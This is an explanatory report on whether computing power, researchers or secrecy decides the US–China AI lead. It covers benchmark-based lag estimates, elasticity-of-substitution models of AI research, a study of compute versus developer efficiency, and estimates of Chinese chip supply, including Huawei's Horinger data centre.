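# Whether Researchers, Computing Power or Secrecy Decides Which Country Leads in AI

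## The three claims and how a national lead is measured

Governments, companies and scholars disagree about what puts a country ahead in artificial intelligence (AI). Some say the deciding factor is computing power, some say it is researchers, and some say it is keeping discoveries secret. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, which build the strongest systems and have most of the world's AI computing power.

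AI models are programs that can write, reason and produce computer code. A model's behaviour comes from its model weights, a very long list of numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers find these numbers by training the model. It attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt goes better. Repeating this many times takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. They count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations. The American company OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models. Developers also differ in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability they get from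 a given amount of compute. A method that halves the operations needed to train an equally good model helps training as much as doubling the number of chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of any model at the time.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it. OpenAI and its American rivals Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. A rival who downloads an open-weight model can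 therefore use it but does not get full instructions for making it.

### Compute, researchers or secrecy

The case for compute begins with the physical nature of chips. A government can count them and stop them at a border, and nobody can copy them like a file. Chips also matter at every stage. Larger training runs have generally produced stronger models, researchers need chips to test new ideas, and the owner's supply of chips limits how much work a finished model can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued along these lines in January 2025 for strict limits on chip sales to China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10% in China, so on this view the United States should be well ahead. Brookings, a Washington think tank, agrees that the United States would hold the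 decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), but argues that China is pursuing other things.

People who put researchers first argue that money can buy chips, but good judgement about how to use them is scarce. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, took this view in 2021 when it called for immigration reform on national security grounds. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) warns that if the people who build frontier models stop coming to America, American spending will buy hardware without the people who can make it useful. It cites US private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in 2025 against China's $12.4 billion, yet Chinese models are close behind. This 23-to-1 ratio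 probably overstates the point, because it leaves out much Chinese state money and because investment in AI companies of every kind is a poor proxy for the compute that goes into frontier models. Chinese models could also be close behind because China is good at copying.

Advocates of secrecy argue that advances in AI are easy to copy. A training method that took a year of experiments to develop may take an afternoon to explain, and stolen model weights run as well as the originals. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for locking down American labs. If that case is right, a country whose discoveries leak can't keep a lasting lead through either chips or talent.

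All sides agree that AI needs both chips and people. They disagree about which input a rival cannot get. Those who make the strong claim for compute assume that ideas spread quickly whatever anyone does, so only hardware is left to separate countries. Those who say secrecy decides the lead assume that labs could keep ideas from spreading by guarding them. Those who say researchers decide it assume that much of the know-how is never written down and moves only when people move.

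### Measuring the lag

Testing these claims requires measuring which country is ahead and by how much. The usual measure is lag, the time between one country's reaching a level of capability and another's reaching it. Epoch AI has calculated lag back to 2023 from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single number. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A statistical fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the observed scores, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

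To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds when the leading American model last scored at or below it. Every frontier model on the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. These data end in December 2025, but the leaders that Mantell and Stewart (2026) named in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 were still all American, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November. "American" here means that the developer is based in the United States, regardless of where its researchers were born or trained.

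Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or eight index points, behind the best closed models, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both comparisons involve many of the same models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. The lag is probably four months here rather than seven mostly because the comparisons cover different dates. The seven-month figure includes the time it took to match GPT-4, while the four-month figure covers only early 2026.

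These are all backward-looking gaps, meaning the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is *D* points ahead and both sides improve steadily, the leader by *a* points a month and the follower by *c*, the backward-looking gap is *D/a* months and the forward-looking gap is *D/c* months. The two gaps are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate.

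In Mozilla's figures, open models trail closed ones but are improving faster. The figures are based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, which are about 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At their own pace, open models would reach the closed models' current level in about 3.1 months.

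The forward-looking gap can also be longer than the backward-looking one. In July 2026, Kimi K3 stood between two OpenAI models on Epoch AI's index, from which scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. If the Chinese trend line continued, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch; on Moonshot's own trend line, the date was late December 2026. Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking figure, which is the usual measure of lag, because no Chinese model was close to matching it.

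*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures, using a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so the measured lag depends partly on when in the release cycle it is taken. The categories "open" and "Chinese" overlap but are not the same, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

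Raschka's numbers also allow a rough check of the July forecast. Claude Fable 5 is a June 2026 model that scaling01 rated almost level with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 within about five months of Fable 5's release. The scales differ, so this does not refute the forecast, but it suggests that forecasts of the gap should have wide error margins.

### Why the figures differ

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller gap, 2.7% in March 2026, and calls the difference between American and Chinese performance "effectively closed". The number comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower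 score.

That percentage means very little because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from both scores would make the gap 8.4% without changing any prediction about votes. Under the usual chess formula, the 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That preference is real but slight, and it can't be converted into a lead in months. It also depends on what voters happen to ask. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

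Harder tasks separate the models more. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, from mathematics to hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives a score of 1,260 to GPT-5.5 and 800 to DeepSeek V4 Pro on a chess-style rating scale, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly twelve times as high. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about two months behind.

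CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and other evidence supports its finding. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, and its questions can end up in training data.

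The measured lead also depends on which skills are tested. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about a third of its lag on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks for AI agents. On cyberattack tasks, however, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's next model roughly equals Anthropic's Mythos 5 of June 2026 in simulated attacks on computer networks. But the institute judges that the lag of open-weight models on such tasks has stayed broadly the same since July, when it estimated four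 to seven months.

The figures are mostly based on models' public launch dates, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs may hold models back too, though scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing, which would make the true lag longer than the published one. Overall, a lag of about three to eight months seems reasonable for 2026, with private tests supporting the upper end.

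### What winning could mean

How much those months matter depends on what a country wants from AI. According to JPMorganChase, the American bank, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage that no rival can overcome, while China is betting that wide adoption and AI built into physical systems will count for more.

A developer that is behind on capability can still win customers on price. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A bank or factory that needs only a competent model may reasonably choose on price.

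If winning means wider use, a country that wants foreign firms to build on its models has a reason to give the weights away, and a leak does it less harm. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's interest in these other contests partly to policy and partly to constraints on its industry. There is less evidence about who leads in use than about who leads on benchmarks. The Next Web reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year on record, nearly nine times the American number, but industrial robots don't necessarily use AI.

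An armed force would care about particular abilities, such as breaking into an enemy's networks, and about how many copies of a model it could run at once. In a war, scaling01 argues, it would matter whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only older, slower ones, even if its best model were just as good. Public benchmarks at least partly measure hacking ability, but they score one model at a time, so they don't measure how many copies a country could run.

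## How researchers and computing power combine to produce progress

Whether researchers or computing power matters more depends on how easily one can replace the other. A lab with few chips may be able to compensate with researchers who choose experiments carefully, test ideas on small models and drop the bad ones early. If that works well, a country can lead with plenty of either input. But if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of computing power before anyone can trust it, extra researchers have to wait for chips, and extra chips help little without ideas worth testing. The scarcer input then limits progress, and which one is scarcer may differ between countries.

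Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole effort. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, just as a second taxi is useless without a second driver.

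### The production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. They wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without extra chips, but the formula applies equally to labs full of people. The output is the speed at which a lab's algorithms improve:

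Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, Ȧ is how fast A is rising, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. K is research compute, the chips that run experiments, and L is labour. The function F combines K and L into a single quantity, research effort. Using more compute for the final training run also gives a better model, even with the same algorithms, but this formula leaves that effect out.

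The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the progress lost when many people work in parallel, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, a country making four times its rival's research effort improves its algorithms only twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

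The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. When it is below 1, the same effort gives a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms get better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. These falling returns help countries that are behind. With φ at 0.5 and no parallel penalty, a leader whose algorithms are twice as efficient as its rival's must make 1.41 times the rival's effort to keep that two-to-one advantage. A country with somewhat fewer chips and people could therefore keep the ratio from growing without copying anything.

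Research effort itself has this form:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and 1 − γ is the weight on researchers. Doubling both inputs always doubles effort. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise effort without limit when σ is 1 or above, but only up to a ceiling when σ is below 1.

### Two countries

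Suppose that compute and researchers have equal weight. Country A has 10 units of compute and 1 of researchers, while country B has 1 unit of compute and 3 of researchers. Their research effort depends heavily on σ:

| σ | A's effort | B's effort | A with twice the researchers | A with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.58 | 1.89 | 5.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.73 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 2.38 | 1.19 |

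When σ is 2.5, A's chips give it a large lead despite its shortage of people, and more chips would help it most. When σ is 0.2, the two countries are level. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −4, so A's compute contributes 10^−4, or 0.0001, to the sum inside the brackets, while its researchers contribute 1. Doubling the compute therefore raises A's effort by only about 0.002%, while doubling the researchers doubles A's effort.

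B, by contrast, would gain far more from compute than from researchers. At the same σ of 0.2, doubling its compute would raise its effort from 1.19 to 2.27, while doubling its researchers would add 0.3%. A chip embargo would hurt B badly, while A would suffer more from losing its scientists.

These results depend on the units. Suppose we count compute in units ten times as large, so that A has 1 and B has 0.1, and keep the equal weights. With σ at 0.2, A now leads by 1.00 to 0.12. With σ at 2.5, B leads by 1.16 to 1.00. Neither country's actual compute has changed, but equal weights mean something different in the new units. The ratio between the countries' results stays the same only at σ = 1. For a real comparison, the weights have to come from data.

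Labs' spending is one source of evidence on how much each input contributes. If a lab spends efficiently in a competitive market, compute's share of its research budget indicates how much additional compute raises research effort. With a 67% share, for example, 1% more compute raises effort by about 0.67%. Ho and Whitfill estimate the share at 59% to 75% for American labs, with 67% as their central figure. At that figure, and near the labs' current mix, doubling compute would raise effort by about 59%, and doubling researchers would raise it by about 26%. Doubling compute therefore appears to raise effort more, but it also costs more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, caution that if labs don't spend efficiently, the shares reflect only what the labs believe about each input.

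Spending shares also can't reveal σ. They measure how much a little more compute helps a lab with today's mix of chips and people, but not how quickly that benefit shrinks as the mix becomes lopsided.

### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. Computing operations have become dramatically cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily do the work of people, labs should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. If they can't, compute per employee should have hardly changed, however cheap the chips became. For a lab that minimises its costs, the formula for F implies

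ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of compute. When the relative price of compute halves, a lab with σ at 2.58 buys about six times as much compute per researcher. A lab with σ at zero buys the same amount as before.

They fitted this equation to 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind or China's DeepSeek. They estimated σ at 2.58, a value at which compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

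But a test on a small model may say little about a model a thousand times larger. If researchers have to experiment at close to full size, each experiment becomes more expensive as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. This is its research compute divided by its training compute T, multiplied by a factor x for how well small experiments predict large ones. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over reliably, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term:

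ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and frontier experiments perfect complements.

The two versions give opposite answers because they interpret the same spending differently. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on staff. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to staff, so by that measure labs were switching to the cheaper input. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because training runs were growing so quickly. By that measure, labs were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't manage without it.

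Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, which allow for doubts about their data, imply rough 95% ranges of 1.3 to 3.9 for the raw-compute version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier-experiments version. These ranges don't overlap, so noise in the data doesn't account for the disagreement. Choosing between the two versions would require knowing how large experiments need to be.

The raw-compute estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a margin of error that includes values well below 1, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes. The frontier-experiments estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

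That consistency is less reassuring than it looks, because the −0.10 estimate contains no information about how labs divided their compute between research and training. The labs' research compute isn't public, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every lab in every year, so in their data K is always a third of T and the number of frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out, so only changes in headcount determine σ. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

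The same flaw weakens their main argument against the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, they argue, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changes a lot. But because K is defined as a third of T, adding T would probably change the estimate whichever version was correct.

Later figures make the fixed ratio look doubtful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The rest went mostly to experiments and making training data. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares for final runs were 22.6% and 12.3%. Part of the difference from the one-third ratio may be due to definitions, since Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models. If labs have shifted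 towards experiments over the decade, both estimates of σ are wrong. An error of the same factor every year would not affect them, because the constant in the equation would absorb it.

The staff numbers have a similar problem. They come from PitchBook, a business-data company, which counts everyone a company employs. This does no harm if researchers' share of the staff stays the same, but a lab that starts selling a chatbot probably hires many people who do no research. Some of the wage figures are also guesses, based on job advertisements and salary websites where company accounts weren't available. The wage problem may matter less, because using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30 and −0.01, almost the same split, though from just 11 observations.

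Including DeepSeek is also a problem, because the method assumes that labs can buy as much compute as they like at the going price. A Chinese lab under American export controls probably can't, so its ratio of chips to people may reflect what it could get rather than what it wanted.

### Later evidence and the tenfold gap

No better estimate seems to have appeared since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and said it was still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. A month later, Tadepalli used a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Those numbers come from economic growth models, which depend on how capital and labour substitute for each other across whole economies. Compute in Tadepalli's model also means the chips that run AI workers, not those used for experiments.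 The figure is a reasonable placeholder but adds no new evidence about research labs.

This uncertainty matters little for modest changes. For a lab with Ho and Whitfill's weights, two-thirds on compute and one-third on researchers, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 30% if σ is 2.58, 26% if σ is 1 and 25% if σ is 0.83. A government deciding whether to admit a few thousand more AI researchers could roughly estimate the benefit without settling the dispute over σ.

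When the gap in compute is large, σ determines whether hiring more researchers can make up for it. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's research compute and wants to match the leader's research effort by hiring. If σ is 2.58, it needs 4.5 times as many researchers as the leader, which a large country might manage. If σ is 1, it needs 100 times as many. If σ is 0.83, even unlimited researchers would bring its effort to only about 72% of the leader's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same kind of ceiling to AI labour. With σ at about 0.83 and roughly equal weights, an unlimited supply of brilliant workers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

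Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency, though it notes that the evidence is limited. Many of the most important advances of the past decade, including the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and models that reason step by step, came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. But such labs can also outbid others for the best researchers, so their record doesn't show whether the compute or the researchers produced these advances. There is also some evidence that labs with less compute can innovate. DeepSeek invented several methods that save compute, and a shortage of chips gives a lab a strong reason to look for such methods.

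All these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable, which is clearly wrong. Tadepalli notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. A gifted researcher may be valuable mainly for knowing which experiments to skip. If so, talent multiplies the effect of compute instead of adding labour.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a test based on this idea, mainly to compare AI models with human experts. Participants get a research problem and 40 hours on a single high-end chip. They decide which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, while an AI agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. Someone who needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result that takes an expert 40 has twice the expert's "experimental taste".

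In the two-country example with σ at 0.2, doubling every researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling compute. It raises B's effort from 1.19 to 2.27 and barely changes A's. In this model, the country with the fewest chips per researcher therefore gains the most from better taste. This result follows from how Jaffe and Sherburn define taste, and they did not observe it in countries or labs. Their multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another. A bigger cluster lets a lab run more experiments at once, but it doesn't give researchers more rounds in which to learn from the results. Taste may therefore be harder to replace with chips than the multiplication suggests.

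Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure σ directly. A lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff and compare their progress, which would be the most convincing test but an expensive one. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Managers could answer in minutes, but few have had their compute doubled while their staff stayed the same, so most would be guessing.

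## How much of the lead computing power explains

Finished models provide another kind of evidence, since spending data can't settle how well researchers substitute for compute. If compute decides who leads, the amount used to train a model should largely predict how good it is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It examines whether the leading developers are ahead because they have proprietary methods that get more out of the same compute or because they train bigger models.

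### The "secret sauce" study

For each model they collected the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They estimated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a score that can't go above 100%. The term δ depends on the release period and captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν, the "secret sauce", is a fixed bonus or penalty for each of ten major developers. All other developers share three such terms, assigned by the size of their models. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

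The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 71% to 85%. The equation also converts other advantages into compute, since adding ν to the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). Shared progress from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025) was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The figure is about 23 for the Chinese company 01.AI, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models, 6 for Google and 5 for Meta, so neither the American nor the Chinese companies were consistently more efficient. OpenAI's figure is about 10, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had no advantage over small developers.

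Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models they studied. Differences between companies explain 14–18%, and almost half of the variation is specific to individual models. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance to compute.

Both results can be true because they concern different comparisons. If a Microsoft model and a DeepSeek model have the same training compute, compute can't explain any difference between them, while the company effects predict a gap of 1.1 in log-odds, as much as a 27-fold difference in compute would produce. The 809 models include many such pairs. But the best models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, differ in compute by a factor of about 5,000 by the study's figures, and no company's methods have an effect equivalent to nearly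 that much compute.

The table splits two changes into their parts, in log-odds. The first is the rise in the best score, and the second is the drop in size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
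| Company effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effects of the single model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Methods matter much more away from the frontier. Minitron 4B needed a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute for a slightly better score, and when the comparison includes small developers, the saving is about 8,000-fold. But some of this saving depends on compute already spent on a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model almost four times its size and retraining what was left, and the compute figure covers only the retraining. A country that is behind can do the same with any strong model it can download, which helps it make competent models with little compute but doesn't by itself put it in the lead.

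### Doubts about the 80–90% figure

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimate of 10^27.6 operations. That is about 200 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which seems like a lot for a model that came out two years later. An overestimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 did much worse than the equation predicts for its size. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, still most of the total gain of 2.5.

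The value of extra compute also seems to fall as models grow. β drops from 0.79 to 0.47 when the sample includes only the larger models of major developers. With the lower β, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, about two-thirds of the gain.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute contributes 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8 (calculated here from the two models' scores, because the printed parts don't add up to the printed total). That result depends on the study's figure of 10^25.8 operations for V3, which is at least 16 times too high if Epoch AI is right. Epoch AI estimates only 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. The likely cause is that the study's formula multiplies by all 671 billion of V3's weights, although V3 uses only about 37 billion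 of them for any one token. With Epoch AI's number and the same β, compute would contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8. This is only a rough guide, because correcting every model of this design would also change β, but it is far below 80–90% of the gain.

The error matters here because V3 is the Chinese model closest to the frontier in these data. The error makes DeepSeek look like one of the least efficient big developers, when it was probably one of the most efficient.

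The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while working through a problem step by step. Adding the ten that Mertens and colleagues had excluded lowered the estimated share of frontier progress due to scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Compute was probably the biggest reason that GPT-4.5 beat Llama 2 70B, but its share is much less certain than the headline figure suggests and may be much smaller for labs that had to economise.

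### The gap in chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, so customs records show roughly where they go. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from these records, that 72% of new compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip provides little more than half the compute of the average chip worldwide.

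Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the total could be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

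Most estimates of the American advantage in computing power fall between seven and ten to one. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, uses seven, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Anthropic, for example, has a tenfold lead over MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

China seems to be held back by a shortage of good chips rather than of electricity or buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that American data centres of all kinds will have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, while Chinese ones have over 24. That ratio of a little over two to one is far smaller than the ratio in AI compute. Chips are scarce in China because of American export controls and because its own industry makes fewer and weaker ones. Somala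 and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The national gap is narrower than the gap between the two companies because China also uses a lot of Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. So removing the export controls would probably not close the gap, at least not quickly.

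### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They worked out how much power each building could handle by counting and measuring the cooling units on its roof, since AI chips give off a lot of heat. This ruled out one of the three zones, where the roofs had few or no cooling towers. In the other two, they looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a tower or the coloured blur of a turning fan.

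They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the working buildings, allowing four months between sale and installation. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each have about two and a half times that of an H100.

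Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, but this share changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* entry gave the American site 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. In its *Huawei Horinger* entry, Epoch AI expects another building to open in late December and raise the Chinese site's total to 104,000, or 7% of the Colossus 2 figure. It projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

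Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the national gap. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese data centres they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China's compute must be spread over many smaller sites. This makes a very large training run harder, but it doesn't reduce the total compute available for experiments or serving users.

### Huawei's chips in use

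DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese lab trying to rely on Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But running a finished model is easier than training one. A training run may tie thousands of chips together for months, so faults in the chips or their software can waste a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

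In August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Huawei hardware, which was still debated. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. If so, training at that scale on Chinese hardware is possible, though it may take more time and effort. Chinese AI chips are also in short supply. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell them abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

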